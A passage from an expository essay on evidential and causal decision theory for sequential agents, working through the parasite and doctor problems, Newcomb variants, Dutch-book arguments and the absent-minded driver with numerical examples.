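which is better than paying 4, so an SPEDT agent skips the doctor. (The paper's appendix prints 20/31 at one point where it should have 10/31, but its final value is right.)

For an SCDT agent, skipping the doctor and petting the kitten is worth $0.4\times(-10)+0.6\times(-2/3)=-4.4$, so it sees the doctor too. The code by Leike and Everitt gives all the values:

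| Plan | SAEDT | SPEDT | SCDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the doctor | **−4** | −4 | **−4** |
| Skip the doctor, refuse the kitten | −4.29 | **−3.55** | −5 |
| Skip the doctor, pet the kitten | −6.07 | −6.89 | −4.4 |

The SAEDT agent sees the doctor and would refuse a kitten if it met one. The SPEDT agent skips the doctor and refuses the kitten. The SCDT agent sees the doctor but would pet a kitten.

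### How a plan becomes good news

Everitt and colleagues explain that an SPEDT agent takes its policy of refusing kittens as a sign that it is healthy. An SAEDT agent draws this conclusion only when it meets a kitten.

This explanation doesn't quite fit the numbers. Conditioning on the plan excludes the histories in which the agent pets a kitten. Among agents that skip the doctor, 20% of the healthy ones pet a kitten, but only $0.2\times0.8=16\%$ of the infected ones do, because most infected agents never meet a kitten. Excluding these histories therefore makes infection slightly more likely.

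Conditioning on the plan lowers the probability of infection because the plan names an idle action. After falling ill, the agent takes one of two meaningless actions, each with probability 0.5. The plan names one of them, so conditioning on it removes half of the histories in which the agent falls ill at once. If the named action had a probability close to 1, the chance of infection given the plan would be about $0.21/0.41\approx0.51$. Skipping the doctor would then be worth about −5.1, and the SPEDT agent would see the doctor. It skips the doctor only if the named action's probability is below about 0.62.

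The explanation does fit a version in which infected and healthy agents are equally likely to meet a kitten. Suppose that half of all agents who skip the doctor meet one, that illness comes only at the end, and that there is no idle choice. Conditioning on a plan to refuse then lowers the probability of infection from 0.5 to 0.4, so an SPEDT agent values skipping the doctor at −4. SPEDT isn't always the more optimistic rule, since an SAEDT agent values skipping at −3.5 here. The SAEDT agent expects a 50% chance of meeting a kitten, in which case refusing would make it much more confident that it is healthy.

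### Planning odd actions for rainy days

If plans are evidence about percepts, an SPEDT agent might try to make bad percepts unlikely by planning strange reactions to them. Suppose it rains half the time. A sunny day is worth 10 and requires no decision. A rainy day is worth 0 if the agent opens an umbrella and −1 if it does a headstand. The agent's model gives the headstand a probability of 0.01 when it rains. The plan to do a headstand is inconsistent with most histories with rain, so the probability of rain given that plan is only $0.005/0.505\approx0.01$. The plan appears to be worth about 9.9, compared with 5.0 for the plan to open an umbrella.

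SPEDT still doesn't prescribe the headstand, because the plan is not time consistent. Once it is raining, the umbrella is worth 0 and the headstand −1, so the agent would change its mind. Everitt and colleagues say requiring time consistency rules out most such policies, but it doesn't rule out those in which the odd action is just as good as the normal one when the agent has to act.

The idle action in the doctor problem is one such case. If the model assigned the two idle actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the agent could plan to take the rare one if it fell ill, and would have no reason to change its mind later, since neither action matters. Skipping the doctor would then appear to be worth about −1.3.

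### Why causal decision theory has one sequential form

One could also define a causal counterpart of SPEDT, in which the agent intervenes on all its remaining actions at once. Everitt and colleagues prove that this gives the same prediction for the next percept as intervening on the next action alone. Intervening on the whole policy removes every factor $P(a_i\mid s,h_i)$ from the present step on, which leaves

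$$P(e_t\mid h,do(\pi_{t:m}))=\sum_s P(s\mid h)\sum_{e_{t+1},\ldots,e_m}\;\prod_{i=t}^{m}P\big(e_i\mid s,h_i\,\pi(h_i)\big).$$

Whatever happened before the last step, the probabilities of the last percept add up to one, so that factor disappears. The factor for the percept before it then disappears in the same way, and so on back to step $t+1$. What remains is

$$\sum_s P(s\mid h)\,P\big(e_t\mid s,h\,\pi(h)\big)=P\big(e_t\mid h,do(\pi(h))\big).$$

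The proof doesn't work for SPEDT because conditioning keeps the action factors. Only one action fits the policy at each history, so these factors don't sum to one and can still shift the weights on hidden states and percepts.

### What each value averages over

The three recursions look alike but compute different kinds of average. In SPEDT, the step-by-step probabilities multiply to give the probability of the whole percept sequence given the plan. SPEDT's value is therefore an ordinary conditional expectation, the average total utility over all histories that fit the plan, weighted by their original probabilities.

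The percept probabilities in SAEDT also multiply to a proper distribution, but in general that distribution isn't the original model conditioned on any event. In the doctor problem, an SAEDT agent that plans to skip the doctor and refuse any kitten starts with a 0.5 probability of infection. It assigns probability 0.4 to becoming certain that it is infected and 0.6 to lowering its probability of infection to 1/21, so its expected future belief is $3/7\approx0.43$. A Bayesian's expected future belief normally equals the current one. Here it is lower because the agent expects to treat refusing as evidence against infection, but doesn't use its planned refusal to revise the chance of meeting a kitten.

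In SAEDT and SCDT, the prediction for a percept doesn't depend on later actions, so both satisfy the same chronological condition as AIXI's environments. Planning backwards from the last step therefore finds the best policy, and the agent will still want to follow it later. In SPEDT, the prediction does depend on later actions, so the agent may later abandon its highest-valued plan, as with the headstand.

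SCDT has a less obvious problem with later percepts. The theorem about causal decision theory concerns only the next percept, and SCDT treats *past* actions as evidence when it predicts the ones after that, even if the agent has only planned those actions. Suppose that the agent decides today whether to pet the kitten and that any illness shows tomorrow. SCDT keeps the chance of infection at 0.5 when it predicts today's percept, but it predicts tomorrow's by conditioning on a history that includes today's action. Petting is then worth $1-0.8\times10=-7$ and refusing is worth $-0.2\times10=-2$, the same values that evidential decision theory gave in the original problem. So an SCDT agent refuses to pet the kitten merely because the illness comes a day later. This flaw doesn't show up in the doctor problem because seeing or skipping the doctor is no evidence of infection.

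The agent could instead intervene on its whole plan and update the weights $P(s\mid h)$ only on percepts. Petting is then worth −4 and refusing −5, as a causal theorist would want. But if the agent still treats past actions as evidence when it reaches tomorrow, it may not stick to its plan. Suppose it can buy a cure tomorrow for 6. Today it expects to lose $0.5\times10=5$ from illness, so it plans not to buy the cure. After petting the kitten, it expects to lose 8 and buys the cure. AIXI avoids both problems because it never treats its own actions, past or planned, as evidence.

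### Moving uncertainty out of the hidden state

SCDT also depends on which facts the modeller puts in the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues take any model $P$ and build another, $P'$, with a single hidden state $s_0$:

$$P'(s_0,h)=\sum_s P(s,h).$$

The new model gives every history the same probability as the old one, so SAEDT and SPEDT choose as before. But the new model has only one possible state, so no action can be evidence about the state. The causal and action-evidential predictions are therefore identical, and SCDT now makes the same choices as SAEDT.

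In the original parasite problem, the new model treats infection as a chance event. The agent suffers from the parasite with probability 0.8 after petting and 0.2 after refusing. Intervening on petting doesn't change these probabilities, so an SCDT agent values petting at −7 and refusing at −2, and refuses. In the doctor problem, the agent still sees the doctor but would no longer pet the kitten.

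A causal theorist can reply that $P'$ is false as a causal model, because it implies that forcing people to pet kittens would make more of them ill. An experiment could settle this, even though both models fit the records equally well. But an agent that has only the records can't work out the experiment's result from them. Everitt and colleagues say that there is still no general principle for deciding what belongs in the hidden state.

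SAEDT and SPEDT need only the probabilities of actions and percepts. Meulemans and colleagues base their agents on SAEDT for two reasons. It suits current machine-learning models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow causal interventions. It also lets agents cooperate in ways that causal decision theory rules out.

### The tickle defence

According to the tickle defence, an evidential agent that has noticed its urge to pet the kitten, or the lack of one, pets the kitten. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) traces the argument to Ellery Eells, who assumed in the early 1980s that a common cause such as the parasite can influence a rational person's choice only through her beliefs and desires. If she knows them, she already has all the evidence that her choice could give her. Eells called this self-knowledge a *metatickle*, since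 a tickle is any feeling that reveals the hidden state. In *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, Vassend (2022) makes the same point with causal graphs. The tickle lies on the path from the hidden cause to the act, so conditioning on it removes the correlation, as conditioning on the cause itself would.

Suppose that 80% of infected agents and 20% of healthy ones feel an urge to pet the kitten, and that the choice depends on nothing else that differs between the two groups. An agent that notices the urge has a 0.8 probability of infection whether or not it pets the kitten, so petting is worth −7 and refusing −8. Without the urge, the probability is 0.2, so petting is worth −1 and refusing −2. Petting is better by 1 in both cases.

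Under the defence, the petting rates of 0.8 and 0.2 therefore don't describe a rational agent that has already noticed its feelings. The defence helps less with the doctor, because the agent has to decide before it meets a kitten and feels anything. An SPEDT agent that plans to pet the kitten whether or not it feels an urge can still treat that plan as evidence of infection, because infected agents are more likely to pet.

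David Lewis agreed that the defence works for a fully rational agent but thought that decision theory should also guide people who don't fully know their own minds, or whose choices have other influences. Huttegger replies that causal decision theory is demanding too, since it requires the agent to weigh all the relevant causal relationships. He prefers to compare the best version of each theory.

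Brian Skyrms raised a different objection, that deliberation may never produce the required self-knowledge. His argument concerns Newcomb's problem, but it also applies to the parasite. Let $g$ be the amount by which petting raises the probability of infection compared with refusing. The evidential value of petting then exceeds that of refusing by $1-10g$. Suppose $g$ is 0.6 while the agent is undecided and shrinks to zero as it becomes certain of either choice. The undecided agent leans towards refusing, which makes it more certain and so reduces $g$. Once $g$ falls to 0.1, the two acts are equally good and the agent stops, almost sure that it will refuse. If it became any surer, petting would look better and it would become less sure again.

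Huttegger's repair lets $g$ keep shrinking while the agent is still learning about its own attitudes, even when the two acts currently look equally good. Once $g$ falls below 0.1, the agent starts to favour petting and eventually becomes certain that it will pet. This works if the agent acts with *integrity*, meaning that its choice depends only on its beliefs, its utilities and the decision rule it accepts. The repair doesn't cover a parasite that moves the agent's hand directly.

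Eells and Sober (1986), in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, defend evidential decision theory without assuming that a common cause removes the correlation between its effects. Vassend, however, argues that conditioning on the right variables can't always reproduce causal reasoning. In his counterexamples, the best act has no influence on the desired outcome.

*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) describes a case that the tickle defense cannot resolve. A prisoner's captors toss a coin and will torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a light that is red with probability 0.9 after tails and 0.1 after heads, and otherwise green. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make the light red in any later round, and then he forgets the round. He is sure that he always makes the same choice when he sees red.

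He now sees a red light. If he doesn't pay, the probability of torture is 0.9. If he does pay, he may be in the second round, seeing a red light that he paid for in the first, so the probability is about 0.87. Under evidential decision theory, he should therefore pay, although paying can't change the coin. A tickle doesn't remove this evidence, because the evidence comes from what he actually chose in the other round.

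### Which rule wins

Everitt and colleagues hold that the better rule is the one that gets the most utility. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that philosophers often say one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He proposes measuring it by $E(U(d))$, the average utility a population would get if a policymaker made everyone follow decision theory $d$.

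In the original parasite problem, a population that always refused the kitten would average −5, since half of its members would still be infected. A population that always petted it would average −4. The evidential agent estimated −2 for refusing, which is the correct average for people who refuse in the existing population but not for a population in which everyone refuses.

Sjölander considers only single decisions, but his measure also applies to the doctor problem. If everyone followed SPEDT, they would all skip the doctor and refuse any kitten, expecting an average of −3.55 but getting −5. Followers of SAEDT and SCDT would all see the doctor and average −4. At a fee of 4.35, SAEDT would also fail, because its followers would skip the doctor, expecting −4.29 but getting −5. Followers of SCDT would still pay the fee.

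These results agree with Sjölander's theorem. If the agents' models are correct and the decision theory affects utility only through the act, causal decision theory does at least as well as any rule that makes everyone choose the same act. A rule that lets acts vary can do better. Under the same assumptions, the best rule is Sjölander's *personal decision theory*, in which each agent maximizes its own utility instead of the population's average. In the doctor problem, only infected agents would then see the doctor and healthy ones would pet the kitten, for an average of $0.5\times(-4)+0.5\times1=-1.5$. But for this rule, a correct model must predict how every act would turn out for the individual agent, so the agents would have to know whether they were infected.

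An evidentialist could object that making everyone follow a theory is an intervention, so the measure favours causal decision theory from the start. One could instead compare people who already follow each theory. In the parasite problem, both comparisons give the same result as long as the parasite doesn't influence which theory people follow, because half of each group is then infected. Isaacs and Levinstein make the same kind of comparison for their prisoner, noting that people who pay are tortured just as often as people who don't and have less money.

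Newcomb's problem is less clear-cut. By Sjölander's measure, causal decision theory wins if switching everyone from evidential to causal decision theory would raise the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing by less than the ratio of the small prize to the large one. With the usual amounts, that ratio is 0.001. A predictor that relied only on age and education wouldn't respond to the switch at all, so two-boxers would earn $1,000 more than one-boxers. When Everitt and colleagues count one-boxing as the winning choice, they assume a predictor that would respond to the switch.

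## Newcomb's problem with a contract, a look and a side bet

In Newcomb's problem the agent chooses only once, so it can't show how an agent should prepare for a choice it will make later. Everitt and colleagues add an earlier step. In one version the agent may first sign a contract, and in another it may first look into the opaque box. The philosopher Arif Ahmed adds a later step, in which the agent bets on whether the predictor was right. In all three versions, the best first choice depends on what the agent will do second.

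### Paying for a contract

For $300,000, the agent can sign a contract that makes it pay $2,000 if it later takes both boxes. The transparent box holds only $1,000, so an agent that has signed does better by taking one box, whatever the other contains. If it signs before the prediction, the predictor foresees this and fills the opaque box. Everitt and colleagues value the four plans as follows, for a predictor that errs one time in a hundred:

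| Plan | SAEDT and SPEDT | SCDT |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, take one box | 700,000 | **700,000** |
| Sign, take both | 699,000 | 699,000 |
| Refuse, take one box | **990,000** | 500,000 |
| Refuse, take both | 11,000 | 501,000 |

The evidential agents would take one box anyway, so they have no use for the contract. The SCDT agent knows that it will take both boxes unless it signs. It compares 700,000 with 501,000 and signs.

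The figure of 501,000 is too optimistic. It assumes that the opaque box is full half the time, but the predictor leaves it empty for 99% of those who take both boxes, so they receive 11,000 on average. The SCDT calculation leaves this out because it intervenes on the later choice as well as the present one, so the agent learns nothing about the prediction from foreseeing its later choice. An SCDT agent would pay at most $499,000 for the contract. A causal agent that treated its later choice as an ordinary event, and predicted it, would pay up to $989,000.

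Once the predictor has made its prediction, neither of these causal agents would sign, because the contract could no longer affect the contents of the box. The timing of the prediction depends on how the predictor works. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that if the predictor relies on the agent's DNA at birth, causal decision theory recommends two-boxing from any point of view after the birth.

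### Refusing to look

The second version has no contract, but the agent may look into the opaque box for free before it chooses. An agent that has looked knows the box's contents, so its choice is no longer evidence about them. Taking both boxes is then better by $1,000 under every rule.

| Plan | SAEDT | SPEDT | SCDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, then take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | **501,000** |
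| Don't look, take one box | **990,000** | **990,000** | 500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | **501,000** |

The SCDT agent takes both boxes whether or not it looks, and is indifferent to looking. Both evidential agents avoid looking. SPEDT assigns a value of 990,000 to looking and then taking one box, but that plan isn't time consistent because the agent would take both boxes once it had looked.

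The evidential agents would even pay not to look. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, calculates that with a predictor that is right 90% of the time, an evidentialist who foresees her own later choice would pay up to $799,000, the difference between the $900,000 she expects from taking one box and the $101,000 she expects if she looks and takes both. SPEDT gives the same figure. An SAEDT agent would pay at most $399,000, because she expects to find the box full half the time even though she plans to take both.

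Paying to avoid information looks irrational, and a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967 explains why. Write $V(a\mid e)$ for the value of act $a$ after learning $e$. Then

$$\sum_e P(e)\max_a V(a\mid e)\;\ge\;\max_a\sum_e P(e)\,V(a\mid e).$$

The left side is the value of choosing after learning $e$, and the right side is the value of choosing without it. The left side can't be smaller, because an informed agent can always do what it would have done uninformed. So free information never lowers the value of a decision, and it raises the value if the agent might act on it, as with the slot machine.

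The proof uses the same weights $P(e)$ for every act, whereas an evidential agent uses $P(e\mid a)$. For this agent, taking one box without looking is worth 990,000. But it knows that it will take both boxes after looking, and using the weights for that choice, it expects only 11,000. A causal agent uses the same weights for both acts, so the inequality holds for it, with both sides equal to 501,000.

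An evidentialist can reply that looking has a disadvantage, which *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes as a loss of evidential control. A commitment to taking one box is evidence that the box is full only if it is made before the look. Evidentialists who pay a modest fee also end up richer than causalists.

Wells grants that they end up richer but denies that this shows they are rational. Someone who looks and then takes only the opaque box, even if it is empty, does better still, since she pays no fee. Yet everyone agrees that it is foolish to leave $1,000 beside an empty box. Like the blondes in the story of the two buttons, she owes her wealth to an opportunity that others never had. Wells concludes that the earnings of two groups are evidence about their rationality only if both had the same opportunities.

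### A coin toss and a light

He then constructs a case that meets this condition. A fair coin decides whether a box holds a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for the same box. A predictor has already forecast whether the agent will pay and has set a light. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and the forecast is "free", and off if the box holds the invoice and the forecast is "pay". In the other two cases, the predictor tosses another coin to set the light. The agent sees the light before choosing, unless it pays a $2,000 fee not to.

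Suppose the predictor is never wrong. These are the evidential values at the second step:

| What the agent knows | Pay for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| The light is on | 3,000 | 2,667 |
| The light is off | −3,667 | −4,000 |
| Nothing about the light | −2,000 | 1,000 |

If the light is on and the agent pays, the box must hold the cheque, because the light is always off for payers with an invoice. If the light is on and the agent takes the box for free, the chance of a cheque is 2/3. With the light off, the chance is 1/3 for an agent that pays and zero for one that doesn't. The evidential agent therefore pays for the box whether the light is on or off. Before seeing the light, it would rather take the box for free, but it knows it will pay if it looks. So it pays the $2,000 fee, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A causal agent looks, ignores the light and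 takes the box for free, gaining $1,000 on average.

The coin gave both agents the same chance of a cheque, so the evidentialist can't blame the difference on the predictor's favouritism. Wells rejects evidential decision theory because of this case.

His evidentialist uses her foreseen purchase as evidence about the light, as SPEDT does. An SAEDT agent can do worse if its model gives even odds that it will pay for the box. It then expects the light to be on half the time, so it expects looking to be worth about −$333, which is better than the −$1,000 it gets by paying the fee. It looks and then pays for the box. Agents that pay for the box find the light off three times out of four, so the SAEDT agent loses $2,000 on average.

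An evidential agent that could bind itself in advance to look and then take the box for free would do as well as the causal one. Some philosophers hold that bad results don't count against a theory if they arise only because its followers can't bind themselves. Wells answers that causal agents can't bind themselves either and still make money.

Ahmed replies in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* that Wells hasn't described a decision problem in which Wells's claim is true. He says the example leaves out details that can be filled in four ways, and that in each version evidentialists do at least as well as causalists, though the evidentialists usually have better opportunities. He also offers a different case in which causalists have equal opportunities and end up poorer.

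### A bet on the predictor

Ahmed's own sequential case, from his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), is called Newcomb insurance. The transparent box is now empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take one box. Before anyone opens it, the agent must bet on the prediction. A bet that the predictor was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The totals are:

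| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet "right" | 125 | −75 |
| Take one, bet "wrong" | 75 | 75 |
| Take both, bet "right" | 25 | 25 |
| Take both, bet "wrong" | 175 | −25 |

A causal agent that foresees its own later choice starts by working out how it will bet. By the time it bets, it has already chosen its boxes, and it treats that choice as evidence about the prediction. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, betting "right" is worth $0.9\times25-0.1\times75=15$ and betting "wrong" is worth −15, so the agent will bet "right".

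Only the first and third rows of the table are then left. Let $p$ be the agent's probability that the predictor expected one box. Taking one box is worth

$$125p-75(1-p)=200p-75,$$

and taking both is worth 25 for certain. The agent takes one box if $p$ is above 0.5 and both if it is below.

In either case, another plan would have paid exactly $50 more whatever the predictor expected. Taking both and betting "wrong" pays $175 or −$25, depending on the prediction, while taking one and betting "right" pays $125 or −$75. Taking one and betting "wrong" always pays $75, while taking both and betting "right" always pays $25.

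Causalists object to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem because the one-boxer could have done better whatever the opaque box held. Ahmed argues that causalists face the same objection here, so they can't use it against evidentialists. An evidential agent takes one box and bets "right", for an expected payoff of 105, and it too could have had $50 more. An SCDT agent makes the same choices, because it treats its choice of boxes as evidence when it predicts what it will see after the bet.

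Wolfgang Schwarz defends the causalist in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*. He argues that an agent controls only its present choice and should treat its later choices like those of another person. Two prisoners who betray each other would both have done better by keeping quiet, but neither could have brought that about alone. Similarly, an agent that took one box and bet "right" might wish that it had taken both and bet "wrong". But if it had taken both boxes, it would still have bet "right" and won only $25.

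Schwarz admits it is puzzling that the agent's two choices in a row differ from its single choice of a whole plan, since it learns nothing between the two stages and wants the same thing throughout. AIXI chooses the same way in both cases. The causal agent doesn't, because it holds $p$ fixed when it compares whole plans but takes into account which boxes it took when it bets. Schwarz accepts the mismatch, since an agent that has to choose in stages never controls the whole plan.

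### Odds that won't settle

Can an agent hold $p$ fixed while it makes up its mind? Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that it can't. Suppose the predictor is right 80% of the time, and the agent gives probability $q$ to taking one box. Then

$$p=0.8q+0.2(1-q)=0.2+0.6q.$$

If the agent compares whole plans, only the two that bet "wrong" remain. Taking one box is worth 75, and taking both is worth $200p-25$. As the agent becomes sure that it will take both, $p$ falls to 0.2 and that plan is worth 15, so it prefers one box. As it becomes sure that it will take one, $p$ rises to 0.8 and taking both is worth 135, so it prefers both. Becoming sure of either plan therefore makes the agent prefer the other. This doesn't happen in the ordinary Newcomb problem, where taking both boxes stays $1,000 better whatever the agent believes.

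The same trouble arose when the agent had to decide whether to shoot the king. *Why Take Both Boxes?*, by Spencer and Wells, replaces the usual dominance argument for two-boxing with one based on the idea that a rule of choice must be able to guide the agent. According to Neal, their condition is that the agent must be able to tell which option is best both before and after settling on it. No plan in Newcomb insurance meets this condition.

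The instability affects agents that compare whole plans, but not the causal agent that worked backwards from the bet. That agent's tentative choice reinforces itself, since leaning towards one box raises $p$ and makes one box look better still. Neal grants this, but he doubts that a first impression should decide the choice, since the point of deliberating is to improve on first impressions. Schwarz's version of causal decision theory instead compares the stable states in which deliberation could end and picks the best. With a nearly perfect predictor, these are taking one box (worth about 125), taking both (about 25) and remaining undecided (75).

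Neal goes further and argues that no ordinary predictor could set up Newcomb insurance. He imagines a display that shows the agent's current choice, a button that switches it, and a timer that makes the choice final at a moment the agent can't foresee. An agent that compares whole plans keeps pressing the button, and its $p$ stays around 0.5. Its final choice is then effectively random, so the predictor is right half the time, but a bet on the predictor is profitable only if the predictor is right more than 75% of the time. A predictor could do better only by simulating the agent's thoughts in detail. But then the agent can't rule out that it is the simulation, whose choice determines the prediction. Neal thinks that in this case causal and evidential reasoning both lead to a sensible decision that no other plan beats.

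His argument is about people, who are hard to simulate. Oesterheld and Conitzer observe that anyone with the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly, so the set-up isn't far-fetched for artificial agents.

### Selling boxes to a causal agent

Oesterheld and Conitzer show how a seller can make money from this kind of instability. The seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 into each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer knows this.

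The seller leaves at most one box empty, so the causal buyer's probabilities that the first and the second box contain money add up to at least 1. At least one of them is therefore 0.5 or more. Buying that box has a causal value of at least $0.50, so he buys it. But whichever box he buys contains money only 25% of the time, so he gets back $0.75 of his dollar on average and loses $0.25. An evidential buyer foresees this and keeps his dollar.

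In the sequential version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and sells the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that if he refuses, he will buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays. He loses money for certain, although he could have kept it by refusing both offers. Philosophers call such a set of deals a *Dutch book*. An evidential agent that expected to become a causal one by Tuesday would pay too, so Oesterheld and Conitzer attribute the loss to the choice the buyer expects to make on Tuesday rather than to his reasoning on Monday.

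SCDT wouldn't pay on Monday. When planning, it treats Tuesday's purchase as an intervention, so it values going ahead at $0.50 or more, just as it overvalued refusing the contract. It avoids the certain loss of $0.20 but takes an expected loss of $0.25 instead. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a similar result for policy-CDT, a theory that evaluates whole plans. Policy-CDT declines Monday's offer but still buys a box when there is only one decision.

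The seller needs very little accuracy to profit, which weakens the defence that a good causal reasoner would be unpredictable. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put any amount between $2.00 and $2.22 into the box and still profit. A coin she can't predict would help the buyer, since a box chosen at random holds $3 at least half the time. But she could watch for coin tosses and empty both boxes whenever she sees one. Random choice would then have a negative causal value, and the buyer would go back to choosing for himself.

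Another defence requires that a choice still look best once the agent is sure of making it. Buying either box fails this test, because the other box then looks better. Declining also fails, because an agent who is sure he will decline should expect both boxes to contain money.

A causalist could also point out that evidentialists change their minds over time. For example, they may want to commit to taking one box before they look, then want to take both afterwards. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that such changes can be reasonable if something happens in between. The look ends the agent's evidential control over the box, just as the prediction in Newcomb's problem ends the agent's causal control over it. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, and the causal buyer's view changes only because Tuesday's choice has become his present one.

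Schwarz's reply about control also applies here. If Tuesday's purchase is like somebody else's mistake, it is sensible to pay $0.20 on Monday to prevent it. That justifies Monday's payment but not Tuesday's purchase, which is a single decision with an expected loss. The purchase is the harder case for causalists to answer. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest one repair that keeps two-boxing. The buyer could consider several probability distributions and judge each option by its worst case. For each box, one of the distributions makes it probably empty, so he buys neither. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is still the better option.

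### Making the decision a cause

A causal agent would pay a lot to commit to one box before the prediction, yet it takes both when it chooses. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) tries to remove this conflict without giving up causal decision theory. He had favoured two-boxing since 1976, but had come to find the standard excuse, that the predictor rewards irrationality, self-pitying.

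An ordinary decision model contains the agent's possible acts and the events that matter to it, but not the decision. Spohn's *reflexive* models add the decision, meaning the state of belief and desire that ends in an intention and then causes the act. This lets the agent consider what its decision causes besides the act.

Spohn starts with a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A scientist offers an agent $10,000 if, by midnight, it intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. A brain scanner checks for the intention. The toxin causes a few hours of sickness, and the agent doesn't have to drink it to get the money. At noon it therefore has no reason to drink, and if it foresees this, it can't form the intention. This analysis is right if the agent decides at noon. But if it decides before midnight, its decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. The best decision then is to drink,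 because $10,000 outweighs a few hours of sickness. For Spohn, being truly decided includes refusing to reconsider, so the agent drinks at noon.

Eells had applied his tickle defence to Newcomb's problem by assuming that some unknown factor influences both the prediction and the decision, so an agent that knows its own decision takes both boxes. Spohn proposes that the decision itself is the common cause of the act and the prediction. Intervening on the decision instead of the act gives, for a predictor that errs one time in a hundred,

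$$P(\text{full}\mid do(\text{decide on one box}))=0.99,$$

$$P(\text{full}\mid do(\text{decide on both}))=0.01.$$

These are the evidential probabilities, so the agent takes one box, but they come from a causal calculation in which nothing affects the past.

The change doesn't turn Spohn into an evidentialist. In the smoking version of the parasite problem, he sees no point in abstaining, because the decision doesn't cause the gene, though it would be different if the desire itself caused cancer. By the same reasoning, his agent pets the kitten, so it makes both choices that Everitt and colleagues count as winning.

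All of this depends on the decision coming before the prediction. In the usual story, the agent first hears of the boxes when standing in front of them. Spohn replies that the agent may have been committed to taking one box all along and only discovers this by deliberating, much as people believe that there are no polar bears in Africa without having considered it. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. Neal rejects this reply because people can reconsider an old view and reach a different conclusion.

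The account is more plausible for a program whose code the predictor has read, since the code fixes the decision before the program runs. But an agent that had resolved to take one box and refused to reconsider would leave the $1,000 behind even after looking into the opaque box and finding it empty.

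## The absent-minded driver, whose beliefs depend on the plan

Most of the agents so far have remembered everything they did. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, asked what happens to planning when the agent forgets. Their driver sits in a bar and plans his trip home. The highway has two junctions that look alike. Leaving at the first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and leaving at the second leads home, worth 4. Driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. At a junction, the driver can't tell which one it is because he doesn't remember whether he has already passed one, and he knows this when he plans in the bar.

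*Imperfect recall* means that an agent loses information it once had. The driver has an extreme form of it, *absentmindedness*, in which he cannot tell apart two decisions on the same trip. His policy must therefore give each action the same probability at both.

### The plan made in the bar

If the driver can't randomize, he has two plans. Always leaving pays 0 and always continuing pays 1, so he should continue. If he can toss a biased coin at each junction and continue with probability $p$, he leaves at the first junction with probability $1-p$, gets home with probability $p(1-p)$ and reaches the motel with probability $p^2$. The plan is worth

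$$V(p)=4p(1-p)+p^2=4p-3p^2.$$

The slope of the expected payoff is $4-6p$, so the best plan is $p=2/3$, which yields $4/3$. Randomizing helps because it sometimes makes the driver act differently at two junctions he can't tell apart. Piccione and Rubinstein show that randomizing never beats the best deterministic plan unless the agent is absentminded.

### Second thoughts on the road

Suppose the driver has no coin and plans to continue. When he reaches a junction, he assigns a probability of 1/2 to being at each one, since his plan takes him through both. Leaving now seems to be worth $0.5\times0+0.5\times4=2$, against 1 for continuing, even though his preferences haven't changed and he has learned nothing, because he knew in the bar that he would reach a junction. If he then reflects that he would have left at the first junction too, he must conclude that he is at the first and should continue,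 which brings him back to his original plan.

A coin doesn't solve the problem. Under the plan $p=2/3$, every trip reaches the first junction and two thirds of trips reach the second, so the probability of being at the first is $1/(1+2/3)=0.6$. Suppose the driver now considers a new probability $p'$ for this junction and any later one. He expects

$$0.6\,(4p'-3p'^2)+0.4\,(4-3p').$$

Continuing with probability $2/3$, as planned, is worth 1.6, but switching to $1/3$ is worth 1.8. The only plan he would not want to change is to continue with probability $4/9$, which is worth just 1.19 when he evaluates it in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein therefore found that the best plan was not time consistent.

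### Treating the other choice as fixed

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency. They argue that the driver controls only the act at the junction where he is, and that he knows the same reasoning will lead to the same act at the other one. He should therefore take his probability $p$ of continuing at the other junction as given and compare the two acts available now. His odds of being at the first junction are $1/(1+p)$, so the values are

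$$\text{leave: }\frac{4p}{1+p},\qquad \text{continue: }\frac{(4-3p)+p}{1+p}=\frac{4-2p}{1+p}.$$

At $p=2/3$, leaving is worth $0.4\times4=1.6$. Continuing is worth $0.6\times2+0.4\times1=1.6$, where 2 is the value of reaching the second junction with a one-third chance of leaving there. Since the two values are equal, the driver has no reason to abandon the plan. Continuing would be better if he expected to continue with probability below $2/3$, and leaving would be better if he expected to continue with probability above $2/3$.

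The expected payoff from continuing exceeds that from leaving by $(4-6p)/(1+p)$, whose numerator is the slope of $V$. A small increase in $p$ makes the driver slightly more likely to continue at every junction along the way, and the slope is the sum of the effects on expected payoff. The driver on the road calculates the average effect per junction, which is this sum divided by $1+p$, the expected number of junctions reached on a trip. At the plan that maximizes $V$, the sum is zero, so the average is also zero.

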